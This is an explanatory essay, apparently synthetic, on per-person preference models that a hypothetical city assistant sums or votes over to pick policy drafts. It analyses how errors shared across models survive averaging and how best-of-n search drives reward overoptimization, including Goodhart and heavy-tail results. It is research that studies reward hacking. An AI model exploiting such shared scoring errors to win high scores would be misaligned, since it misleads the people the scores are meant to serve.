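# Shared errors in per-person preference models when their sum or vote is optimized

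## Per-person preference models and the objective built from them

A preference model, or reward model, is a learned function that scores options (answers, plans, draft texts), and its scores should be higher for options a person would like more. AI developers commonly fit one model to the pooled judgements of many people and then optimize their system for high scores. A newer approach fits a separate model to each person, so that a system serving a whole population can account for how people differ. The system combines these scores by some rule into an aggregate objective and chooses the option that does best on it. Each model is an imperfect estimate of one person's preferences, and the estimates can be wrong in the same direction.

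Suppose a city runs an assistant that writes policy statements and has a preference model for each of 1,000 residents. When the council asks it a question, such as whether to close the high street to cars, the assistant generates several drafts and predicts how much each resident would approve of each one. It then adds up the 1,000 predictions for each draft and publishes the draft with the highest total, without showing any of the drafts to residents first.

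Similar systems exist. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) had people in the UK, in groups of four or five, write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model turned the opinions into 16 candidate statements, a second model predicted how far each participant would agree with each candidate, and the participants then rated the candidate with the best predicted result for the group. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, the Habermas Machine, as using a simulated election. The paper also sketches how it might serve 1,000 residents: a hundred virtual tables of ten, then clusters of tables, then agreement among the clusters. The original experiments used groups of at most five, whose members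 ranked and criticised the statements themselves, a check that is missing from the imaginary city.

### Learning a score from comparisons

The evidence about a resident usually consists of pairwise comparisons: two drafts, and a record of which one the resident preferred. (Ratings can serve too. Bakker and colleagues turned each participant's ratings of six statements into up to 15 such pairs.) The standard way to get from choices to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two drafts, then

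P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If a resident's model gives draft A a score of 2.0 and draft B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the predicted chance that the resident picks A is 82%. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If the resident picked B, which had a predicted chance of 18%, training would pull the two scores closer together.

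Only the gap between scores enters the formula, and this matters once there are many models. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, anyone can add a constant to all of a model's scores on a given question without changing a single prediction. In a sum that is harmless, since every draft's total moves by the same amount. A rule that looks at the least satisfied resident is another matter: a resident whose scores all happen to sit five points low would look like the worst-off person under every draft and would settle the outcome alone. (Their remedy is a small penalty during training that keeps the scores near zero.)

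The spread of each person's scores also causes a problem when the scores are summed. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) notes that the size of a person's weights acts as a consistency parameter in the Bradley–Terry formula. The more consistently someone answers comparisons, the more widely spaced their scores are, so a raw sum gives them more influence even if they don't care more.

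A preference model becomes per-person by taking in information about the individual. Bakker and colleagues' model takes a participant's written opinion and the statement as input, so a single network serves everybody and only the opinion changes from person to person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each of 1,052 Americans and told it to answer as that person. Freedman describes a more compact kind of model, which represents each person as a short list of weights on a few shared scoring functions.

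None of these models is a faithful copy of a person. The interview-based simulations matched people's answers on a large social survey 69% of the time, while the people matched their own answers 81% of the time when they retook it two weeks later. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) covers policy choices, which are closer to the city's case. It reports that language models were 65% to 77% accurate at predicting which of two proposals a citizen would prefer when both came from the same candidate's programme, where guessing would be right half the time. A resident's model could therefore easily be wrong about one choice in three or four, and the rest of the argument depends on how those errors are correlated across residents.

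### Sum, vote and minimum

With the scores in hand, the assistant still has to decide what "best for everyone" means. Three residents and three drafts are enough to make the usual rules part ways:

| Draft | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 9 | 17 | 3 |

C has the highest total score because one person rates it very highly. A wins a majority vote because two of the three people prefer it to either alternative. Maximizing the lowest score selects B, which no one strongly likes or dislikes.

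A sum makes sense only if a point of approval means the same for everyone. Bakker and colleagues assumed this for simplicity and used a family of rules ranging from the average to the minimum. In a separate test, they found no reliable difference between these rules in participants' average or lowest expressed agreement. Tessler and colleagues call the comparability assumption questionable and add that it may reward people who overstate how much they like or dislike an option. The Habermas Machine therefore turns each person's predicted scores into a ranking and counts the rankings as ballots, which discards the size of the gaps between scores. The ballots are still predictions, so they inherit any errors in the scores.

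### Searching for a high score

The simplest way to optimize a score is best-of-n, which draws n candidates from a generator, scores them all, and keeps the top one. The city's assistant does this with its drafts. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator itself over many steps so that it produces high-scoring text more often. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for straying too far from the original generator.

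KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the usual measure of how far an optimized generator has moved from the original. It is zero when the two produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) computes it for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for 16 drafts, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. KL divergence is a fair measure of optimization pressure within one method, but a poor way to compare methods. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

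Gao and colleagues gave the name overoptimization to pursuing a learned score so far that it starts to damage what the score was meant to measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it strictly, as the regime in which a higher learned score comes with lower real reward. A slightly wider definition also includes the stage where real quality stalls while the learned score keeps rising.

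An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) is small enough to work through by hand. A generator produces three possible outputs; call them drafts. A good one with real acceptability 0.9 and a middling one with 0.6 each turn up 49% of the time. A bad one, with 0.4, turns up 2% of the time, and it happens to be full of some irrelevant feature that the preference model likes. The learned score is 60% real acceptability and 40% that feature, which gives the good draft 0.62, the middling one 0.48 and the bad one 0.64. On everyday output the score looks sound, since it ranks the two common drafts correctly. Best-of-n then does the following:

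| Drafts drawn | Chance that the bad draft wins | Average learned score | Average real acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little search helps because it filters out the middling draft. More search makes the batch more likely to contain the rare bad draft, which is selected whenever it is present. The learned score rises all the way down the table.

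If all 1,000 residents have these same tastes and their models share this weakness, each draft's total is 1,000 times its score from a single model. The bad draft therefore wins exactly as often as before, and it would win a vote unanimously.

### True utility, shared error and individual error

For resident i and draft a, the model's score splits into three parts:

sᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a) + c(a) + eᵢ(a)

Here uᵢ(a) is the true utility, or what resident i would really think of draft a. The shared error c(a) is the same in everyone's model, so it has no subscript i. The individual error eᵢ(a) is the remaining error, which is particular to resident i's model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses nearly the same split for panels of AI judges, except that the judges all estimate one common quality, whereas each resident has their own utility.

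Averaging over residents reduces the models' individual errors but not the error they share. On a given draft, some models' predictions are too high for reasons peculiar to them and others are too low, so over 1,000 residents these errors mostly cancel. The shared error has the same sign and size in every model, so averaging leaves it unchanged. If individual errors are independent and typically about 1 point in size, their average over 1,000 models is typically about 0.03. A shared error of 0.3 is smaller than the typical individual error in any one model, but after averaging it is ten times as large as what remains of the individual errors. Signing up another 9,000 residents would shrink the 0.03 to 0.01 and leave the 0.3 unchanged.

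Sometimes only some of the models share an error. Tessler and colleagues worry that a model may wrongly predict the preferences of people unlike those who supplied its training data, such as people who write in non-standard English. If 200 of the 1,000 models share an error of 1 point, the average moves by 0.2 points, even if all other errors cancel out.

Real disagreement is easy to mistake for error. Suppose a draft proposes a bus lane, and the shopkeepers' models score it low while the commuters' models score it high. If the shopkeepers do dislike bus lanes, the low scores reflect their true utilities, which the sum is meant to count. But one shopkeeper's low score might come from a few careless clicks in the comparison data, which is individual error, and it would look the same as a low score from real dislike.

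Shared error can look like real agreement among residents. Suppose every model overrates drafts that promise "a full public consultation", which residents have learned to distrust. The 1,000 scores for such a draft agree closely, much as they would for a draft that was truly popular. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot separate the two cases, because moving any amount from the shared error to real quality leaves every score unchanged. Telling them apart requires either further assumptions or an external anchor, meaning evidence from outside the models, such as a new vote by the residents.

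Some evidence suggests that models of real individuals share errors. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to the twins and the same people in 19 studies. On a typical question, the twins' average answer differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers equate to the precision of asking roughly ten people. The studies averaged about 700 participants each, so errors particular to single twins should have mostly averaged out. Some of the remaining errors had a direction. For instance, the twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts. However, these errors were on ordinary survey questions, and nobody had searched for the questions on which the twins did worst.

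The city needs to know whether using many people's models keeps the top-scoring draft a good one, or whether the models' shared errors determine which draft scores highest. Freedman argues that a sufficiently diverse jury of personal models should dilute the idiosyncratic flaws of any one of them. That is right about individual errors, but it gives no reason to expect a jury to dilute a flaw that all its models share.

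Most experiments on this point differ in design from the city's. Researchers train several models on one set of labels, optimize their combined score, and check the result against a better judge. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with groups of five models and found that combining them helped, but that all five shared some errors. The models in such a group all estimate one true utility, so every difference between them is error, and any bias in the labels goes into all of them. The city's 1,000 models each learn from a different resident's choices. One resident's quirks as a labeller should stay in that resident's model, which is a reason to expect less shared error than in these experiments.

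The per-person models could instead be nearly the same, because there is little data on each person and the models rely heavily on what they have in common. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a population part and a personal part. On two real datasets, the personal part did not reliably improve predictions of unseen choices. If the residents' models were like that, the assistant would in effect be adding up 1,000 copies of one model's score. The method did recover strong personal preferences that the researchers had planted in artificial data, but it may have missed weaker ones in the real data.

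## How per-person models are built and what they share

How similar the city's 1,000 models are depends partly on how its developers build them. They could train a separate network for each resident, give each resident a small part of a shared network, or describe each resident with a few numbers.

### Separate networks and separate heads

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compared ways of modelling individual annotators on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had each labelled an average of about 4,800 posts as hate speech or not, giving every post about three labels. The task differs from choosing between policy drafts, but the modelling problem is similar because people have their own consistent views and the record of their judgements is incomplete.

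In one design, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT, a pretrained language model, on each annotator's labels. The 18 networks shared their starting weights and the pool of posts, but little else. In another design, the researchers trained a single copy of BERT on everyone's labels. It turned each post into a list of 768 numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator, called a head, used that list to predict the annotator's verdict. Each head has about 1,500 adjustable parameters, while the part shared by all 18 annotators has roughly 110 million.

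The shared network predicted individual annotators' labels better than the private networks did, with an F1 score of 63.2 against 60.9. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Davani and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared layers, which let every head benefit from posts its annotator never saw. The same layers can also carry one annotator's mistakes into another's model.

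Training a separate network for each person works worst for people who have labelled little. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used datasets in which some annotators had labelled far more than others. In the Nigerian Pidgin dataset, one annotator supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676. They grouped annotators who tended to agree and trained one model per group. This extra sharing helped with thin data, as the group models' combined vote matched the majority label better than the per-annotator models' combined vote on 11 of 15 datasets.

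The Gab study also contains an early sign of shared error. When the 18 heads disagreed about a post, their majority vote was more often wrong, so disagreement was a useful warning. But the heads were nearly unanimous on a small share of the posts they got wrong. These were probably mostly hateful posts that they labeled harmless, since the heads almost always disagreed on false alarms. Some may not have been errors, because the "right" answer came from about three people, who may not have been representative of the 18 annotators.

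In other systems, the only personal part is a description of the person, which a single network takes as input along with the text. Bakker and colleagues' model uses a written opinion as the description, while variational preference learning uses a list of numbers computed from the person's past choices. In both cases, everyone shares the whole network that turns the description and the text into a score.

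### A shared basis with personal weights

In 2025 three groups published nearly the same compact design: Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), and Bose, Xiong and colleagues, in *LoRe* (2025). Each learns a reward basis, meaning a small set of K scoring functions that everybody shares, and describes a person by K weights. In the notation already used for resident i and draft a, with v₁ to v_K for the basis functions,

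sᵢ(a) = wᵢ · v(a) = wᵢ₁v₁(a) + wᵢ₂v₂(a) + … + wᵢ_K v_K(a)

This resembles a network with one head per person, except that the shared part outputs perhaps six numbers instead of 768. With six functions, 1,000 residents and 5,000 drafts, all 5 million scores can be computed from 6,000 weights and 30,000 basis scores. A table of scores like this is called low-rank.

Adding up the residents gives

Σ sᵢ(a) = (Σ wᵢ) · v(a)

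so the city's total is itself the score of a single model, whose weights are the residents' weights added together. A system that maximizes the sum is searching one learned function, however many people went into it.

The versions differ in ways that affect the errors. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be zero or positive and to add up to one. Their basis is a linear map on 4,096 numbers that a frozen, ready-made reward model computes for each text. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, allows negative weights and trains a small language model to produce the basis scores. Barreto and colleagues also allow negative weights. They want far more shared parameters than personal ones, and they point out that too many features could in effect split the system into independent models, one per rater, which they usually don't want. They aim to predict the preferences of people who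 were not in the training data, and only features that people have in common help with that.

### From a basis error to everyone's score

Suppose resident i's true utility is wᵢ · v*(a), where v* is the correct basis, and the learned basis is off by δ(a) on this draft, so that v(a) = v*(a) + δ(a). If the resident's weights are exactly right, subtracting the true utility from the score leaves

error of resident i's model = wᵢ · δ(a)

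The models for all the city's residents share the same δ(a). They differ in how each resident's weights combine its components, so the models for two residents with the same weights make exactly the same error on every draft.

For example, a basis might have two functions, one for how clear a draft is and one for how much it would cut traffic. Ana and Ben want less traffic, and Carl wants more. A draft about the high street has true scores of 2 for clarity and 1 for traffic reduction. It is full of headings and figures, and the learned functions give it 2.4 and 2.0, so the error is δ(a) = (0.4, 1.0).

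| Resident | Weight on clarity | Weight on cutting traffic | True utility | Learned score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.4 | +1.4 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | +0.9 |
| Carl | 1 | −1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Total | 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 8.2 | +1.7 |

Carl's error is negative because he dislikes cuts to traffic and the model overestimates how much the draft would cut it. A rival draft that deserves scores of 2.4 and 0.8, and receives them, has a total of 7.6. It loses even though it is the better draft for these three people.

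The traffic function is wrong by 1.0 and the clarity function by only 0.4, yet clarity accounts for 1.2 of the 1.7 points of total error. All three residents like clarity, so their errors add up, whereas on traffic Carl's error cancels most of Ana's and Ben's. In general, the average error over a population is w̄ · δ(a), where w̄ is the average weight vector, so a basis error survives averaging to the extent that people agree about the quality in question. This average is the shared error c(a) of the earlier decomposition. The rest of resident i's basis error, (wᵢ − w̄) · δ(a), is part of the individual error and sums to zero over the whole population.

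The same algebra gives the correlation between two people's errors. If the basis functions err independently and by similar amounts, the correlation across many drafts is the cosine of the angle between the two people's weight vectors. It is 0.95 for Ana and Ben, 0.32 for Ben and Carl, and zero for Ana and Carl. LoRe does not allow negative weights, so the cosine cannot be negative either. Under that rule, Carl's taste would need a separate basis function, such as one for ease of driving, and its errors need not mirror those of the traffic function.

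Whether real populations contain enough Carls is an empirical question. In one set of experiments, Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text at random. Where likes and dislikes were equally probable, the average weight would be close to zero. A sum over many such users would lose most of the basis error and the noise, but also most of the signal, because the users have no preferences in common. When the researchers used publicly available reward models to stand in for groups of real people, the models agreed so often that the researchers discarded every example with two or fewer dissenters. Eldagla and colleagues' results on real data also suggest that people's preferences overlap.

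Two further errors can arise. The first is an error εᵢ in resident i's fitted weights, which adds εᵢ · v(a) to the score. These errors tend to cancel across residents if they are independent. Newer work mostly addresses this first kind of error. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), for example, criticizes earlier methods for treating a person's weights as certain, but keeps the shared basis. The second error arises when residents care about something that no basis function measures. If 600 residents want more trees and the basis doesn't capture trees, all 600 models miss that preference.

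### What a few answers can teach

PReF can estimate a new person's weights from about ten answers. In tests with users role-played by a language model, its personalized responses beat the original model's in 77% of comparisons after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. PReF chooses each question to reveal as much as possible about the weights, and 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a separate model for each user instead, each model needed about 25 times as much data to perform equally well.

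LoRe works with similar amounts of data. The table shows the share of new people's unseen choices that LoRe predicted correctly, alongside the share for a single model trained on everyone's pooled choices.

| Data | Comparisons per new person | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 20 new raters | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
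| PRISM, chats with people from 75 countries | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

These gains on ordinary choices are real, but ten either-or answers can come out in only 1,024 ways. A system that picks its questions by a fixed rule can therefore assign a new resident at most 1,024 different models. Everything those answers don't determine comes from the shared parts, including what counts as clear, how a promise of consultation comes across, and how to score a draft unlike any the resident has seen. A resident who has never judged a draft with fabricated traffic statistics has given the model no evidence about such drafts, and the weights have no room to store any. If a shared basis function overrates these drafts, so will the model of every resident whose weight on that function is positive.

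More answers would help only up to a point, because fitting the weights cannot repair the clarity function itself. If a resident rejects several drafts that the function overrates, the fitting process can lower the weight on clarity, but that makes the model worse on all the drafts where the function was right.

The basis can also carry errors from data that didn't come from the people being modeled. Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using 15 comparisons to fit each one, and the volunteers preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time. The basis came from a language model playing 84 invented users, each with two traits, such as a liking for short answers. It was evidently good enough to be useful, but anything the language model got wrong about how people with those traits judge a text went into all 28 models.

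Barreto and colleagues prove a result on how much data such systems need. With m raters who each judge n pairs, the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population is, for large m, at most about

√( (2g/m) × (within/n + between) )

Here "within" is how much the model's loss (its penalty for wrong predictions) varies between comparisons for the same rater, "between" is how much the average loss varies across raters, and g depends only on the level of certainty required. Only the "within" term shrinks as n grows, so with a fixed set of raters the bound never reaches zero, however many comparisons each rater answers. A fixed number of comparisons is therefore best spread over as many people as possible. For the city, this favours a short questionnaire for all 1,000 residents over a long one for 50. The result assumes that new drafts come from the same distribution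 as the training drafts, which soon stops being true when a system searches thousands of drafts for the highest score.

The researchers also ran a small optimization test. For each prompt, their personal model and an ordinary pooled model each picked the best of up to 40 responses for a simulated user whose true preferences were known. The personal model's pick won more often as the number of responses grew. The model chose for one user at a time and was compared with another learned model, so the test does not show whether the true quality of its picks had begun to level off or fall.

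### A jury on a frozen basis

Freedman assembles these parts into a system much like the city's. Developers learn a reward basis, along with each person's weights, from a large set of comparisons by many people. To answer a question, a language model writes a varied set of candidate answers, a jury of personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round, because adding a near-duplicate of an answer does not change its outcome. As society's values shift, the developers put a small selection of the original questions to new participants, fit weights for them on the old basis, and add them to the pool of jurors. These updates take little work because the basis never changes.

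The demonstration uses simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman set by hand how much each group cares about six moral dimensions from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Every candidate answer is rated on each dimension, and these ratings are the basis. The models were fitted to about 20 comparisons per juror and ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way as the juror's true utility.

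That figure measures only errors in the weights. The jurors' true utilities and the fitted models use the same ratings, so δ(a) is zero for every answer and the demonstration contains no basis error. Freedman also proves a bound on how far the jury's values can drift from the population's, with terms for badly fitted weights, too few jurors and out-of-date jurors. The bound omits basis error too, because the proof represents each person by the weights that best approximate their utility within the frozen basis.

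Freedman's settings allow a rough estimate of the effect of such an error. Every simulated group gives care a positive average weight, while the groups' average weights on purity range from −0.6 to 1.2. In a jury drawn evenly from the three centuries, rating an answer one point too high on care would raise the average juror's score by about 0.87, and the same error on purity would raise it by about 0.32. New jurors would change these figures only to the extent that they weighed care or purity differently, because they would use the same faulty rating.

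### Where shared errors come from

Low-rank models share errors by construction. An alternative is to train a separate model on each resident's own choices, though this requires more data. Separate training removes one source of shared error, the pooled preference data, through which careless or unrepresentative raters can distort everyone's scores. But it removes that source completely only if the starting network was not already trained on pooled preferences. LoRe's frozen reward model was, and so were most chat models a developer might start from.

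Training a separate model for each person does not remove the errors the models share from pretraining. If all 1,000 models start from the same backbone, they begin with the same associations, and a few dozen comparisons will change very few of them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models trained on identical preference data still leaned towards different values depending on their base language model. Starting residents' models from several different backbones would make this error less uniform, at least where the backbones differ.

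The texts that people compare are another source of shared error. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses written to reflect different values, and had 21 language models answer the same everyday prompts. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. Preference datasets usually ask people to choose among answers like these. On average, a set of four sampled responses had a 15% chance of including one that reflected traditional values.

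Someone who would have liked a religious answer to a message about grief can't reveal this by choosing among four secular ones. Training a separate model for that person doesn't help, because everyone's data lacks the same evidence. When Zhang and colleagues changed the candidates by asking a single model for four responses that represented diverse values, the chance of including a traditional one rose to 60%, and standard training methods became much better at learning such tastes. They found this more effective than sampling from all 21 models.

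People also share biases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that users tend to prefer longer responses and that reward models pick this up. If residents truly like longer drafts, the scores are right. But if they click on the longer draft because it looks thorough, and would think less of it after reading it, every resident's model learns the same mistake from their clicks. Training 1,000 separate models instead of one doesn't reduce this error, and collecting more clicks from each resident would only reinforce it.

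The last source is extrapolation, meaning how a model scores drafts unlike anything in its training data. In a low-rank system, the residents' models extrapolate in related ways because they all use the same basis functions. This is less certain with separately trained networks. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently when the inputs change. Networks trained on different residents' choices might differ at least as much. If they do, their errors on unfamiliar drafts are partly individual, and those individual parts would tend to cancel in a sum over many residents. But networks that share a backbone and were trained on the same kinds of text may still overrate some of the same drafts, and a search for the highest total is likely to find those drafts.

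## Theory: what optimizing a sum does to a shared error

A few assumptions are enough to calculate what shared errors cost the residents when the assistant searches for the highest total, and the answer runs from mild disappointment to disaster depending on which assumptions hold. In the formulas below, n is the number of residents whose models the assistant sums and K is the number of drafts it searches. (K no longer counts basis functions.)

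### The error that averaging leaves

Suppose each model's total error, shared and individual parts together, varies from draft to draft with variance σ², and any two residents' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of the covariances of all n² pairs of errors, divided by n². In n of those pairs an error meets itself and contributes σ². Each of the other n(n − 1) pairs contributes ρσ². Hence

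variance of the average error = σ² (1/n + (n − 1)ρ/n)

The first term vanishes as residents join, and the second approaches ρσ², the variance of the shared error. A set of independent models would have an average error of variance σ² divided by their number, so the correlated set is worth

effective number of models = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, ten models are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, 100 to 4.8 and 1,000 to 4.98. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is five here. Much weaker correlations also reduce the effective number substantially in a large population. For example, 1,000 models with ρ = 0.01 are equivalent to 91 independent ones. The earlier example, with a shared error of 0.3 points and individual errors of 1 point, corresponds to ρ = 0.08 and an effective number of 12.

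Afrin and Shihab derive both formulas for panels of AI judges, and note that survey statisticians have long used the same algebra. Interviewing 50 people from one street tells a pollster less than interviewing 50 from all over town. If correlations differ between pairs of residents, the average correlation over all pairs replaces ρ. Residents with opposed tastes lower this average because their basis errors point in opposite directions.

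### What search adds

These variances describe a typical draft, but the assistant publishes the winner of a search, and winning is easier with a large positive error. Afrin and Shihab bound the effect. Let v be the variance of the average error. On average, the winner's score overstates its true value by at most

√(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. The proof is short. The winner's error cannot be larger than the largest error among the K drafts. For any positive number λ, the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2, and choosing λ = √(2 log K / v) makes that expression as small as possible, which gives the bound. By a similar argument, the winner falls short of the best draft in the batch by at most twice as much on average.

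The judges all estimate one common quality, but the proof only requires that the panel's score equal the truth plus an error. Every step still holds if the residents' average true utility replaces the common quality, so the bound also applies to a population that disagrees about everything.

It does need other assumptions. All the models must score on a common scale. Their errors must average zero over the drafts the generator produces for a given question, though a constant offset would raise every score without changing the winner. The errors must also be sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution of variance v. Measuring the variance does not establish this. The drafts' errors need not be independent, and the assistant may use earlier scores to decide what to write next, provided that the errors still average zero and meet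 the same sub-Gaussian limit given everything it has seen. The paper warns that repeated training against the models can break this last condition by steering the assistant towards drafts whose scores are no longer calibrated.

The error grows slowly as more drafts are searched. Going from 1,000 drafts to a million raises the bound by a factor of only 1.41. But once n is well past 1/ρ, adding residents does almost nothing to offset even this small increase.

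### Agreement among people and agreement among errors

Averaging over residents shrinks both their true differences in taste and their models' errors, by the same algebra. The condition that follows is derived from the variance formula and does not come from Afrin and Shihab's paper.

Let each resident's true utility vary across drafts with variance τ², and let r be the correlation between two residents' utilities. The average utility has variance τ²(1/n + (n − 1)r/n). If utilities and errors are Gaussian and independent of each other, a high average score is on average due to real utility in proportion to utility's share of the variance:

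real share = τ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / [τ²(1 + (n − 1)r) + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

This rises with n only if r is greater than ρ. Adding residents therefore makes the winning score more trustworthy only if their opinions of the drafts are more correlated than their models' errors. If the errors are more correlated, the residents' tastes average out faster than the errors do, and error makes up a growing part of the winning score.

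Take 1,000 residents, with utility and error variances of 1, a utility correlation of 0.1 and an error correlation of 0.2. The assistant picks the best of 1,000 drafts. The average utility has variance 0.101 and the average error 0.201, so the average score has variance 0.302. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's average score at 3.24 × √0.302 = 1.78. A third of the variance is real, so the residents' average gain over a random draft is 0.60, and the other 1.19 is error. (Afrin and Shihab's bound allows for 1.67.)

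With independent errors, the winner would score only 1.03 but the residents would gain 1.02. The less impressive score comes with the better draft.

None of this makes it better to consult fewer people. The table shows what happens if the assistant sums only some residents' models and publishes the winner for everyone.

| Models summed | Winner's average score | Real share of it, for the residents included | Gain to all 1,000 residents | Gain if errors were independent |
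|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.58 | 50% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 40% | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 34% | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.78 | 33% | 0.60 | 1.02 |

Optimizing one resident's model gains that resident 2.29 but does almost nothing for the rest. Summing more models makes the objective more representative, which outweighs the fall in the real share. This benefit soon levels off, however, and going from 100 residents to all 1,000 adds less than 0.02, while halving the error correlation to 0.1 would add 0.13.

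Which of the two correlations is larger in practice depends partly on how developers build the models. In a low-rank system, under the conditions already described, the correlation between two residents' basis errors equals the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. If the true qualities also vary independently and by similar amounts, the correlation between the residents' utilities equals the same cosine. With basis errors alone, the real share then stays the same however many residents join. Errors in fitting each person's weights average out as n grows, which raises the real share. But if the largest basis errors are in qualities that nearly everybody likes, such as clarity, the real share falls as residents join, because the errors are more correlated than the utilities. It rises if those errors are in contested qualities, such as traffic reduction.

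### Why the Gaussian case disappoints without disaster

In the Gaussian example, two thirds of the winning draft's score is error, so a council that believed the scores would expect three times the real gain. More search still always helps, because the real gain remains a third of the score and grows with it. With a million drafts instead of 1,000, the residents' gain would rise from 0.60 to about 0.89, while the overstatement would rise from 1.19 to about 1.78.

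This does not depend on errors being unrelated to quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the true value and the error be correlated, as long as the two are jointly Gaussian. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If a is the variance of the true value, b that of the error and c their covariance, the real fraction of a very high score is

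(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They prove this for cases where the value varies more than the error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. In the city's example the error varies more, so the fraction could be negative, but only if the correlation between value and error were below about −0.71. The scores would then do worse than a coin toss at ranking ordinary pairs of drafts, and a small test with real residents would reveal this. So a Gaussian score that is informative about ordinary drafts is also informative about extreme ones.

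The score becomes a poor guide for choosing among the highest-scoring drafts. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, among drafts scoring above a threshold, the correlation between score and true value falls towards zero as the threshold becomes very high, even though the average true value of those drafts keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

Experiments do not always match this prediction. In Gao and colleagues' tests, real quality eventually fell, which cannot happen if a fixed, positive share of the score reflects real quality. At least one of the Gaussian assumptions must be wrong for those models, and there are two main candidates for which one.

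### Heavy tails

Huge errors may be more common than they would be under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls an error heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does under a power law. The paper proves that if error and utility are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the utility's, then the expected utility of options scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all options as the threshold rises.

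This happens because an enormous score is far more likely to come from one extreme error than from exceptional utility, or from moderately large amounts of both. When the error accounts for the score, the score is no evidence of high utility, so the draft's expected utility is the same as that of a draft picked at random. By contrast, if the errors are independent and thin-tailed and utility is unbounded, expected utility grows without limit.

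Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out the more realistic case where utility has a maximum, for best-of-n selection. Their results give four kinds of outcome:

| Error added to the true utility | Utility of the winner as search grows |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, equally spread on all options | Approaches the maximum |
| Laplace (tails fall exponentially) | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
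| Power law | Returns to the average of a random option, usually after an initial rise |
| Gaussian, but most spread out on bad options | Can fall below that of a random option |

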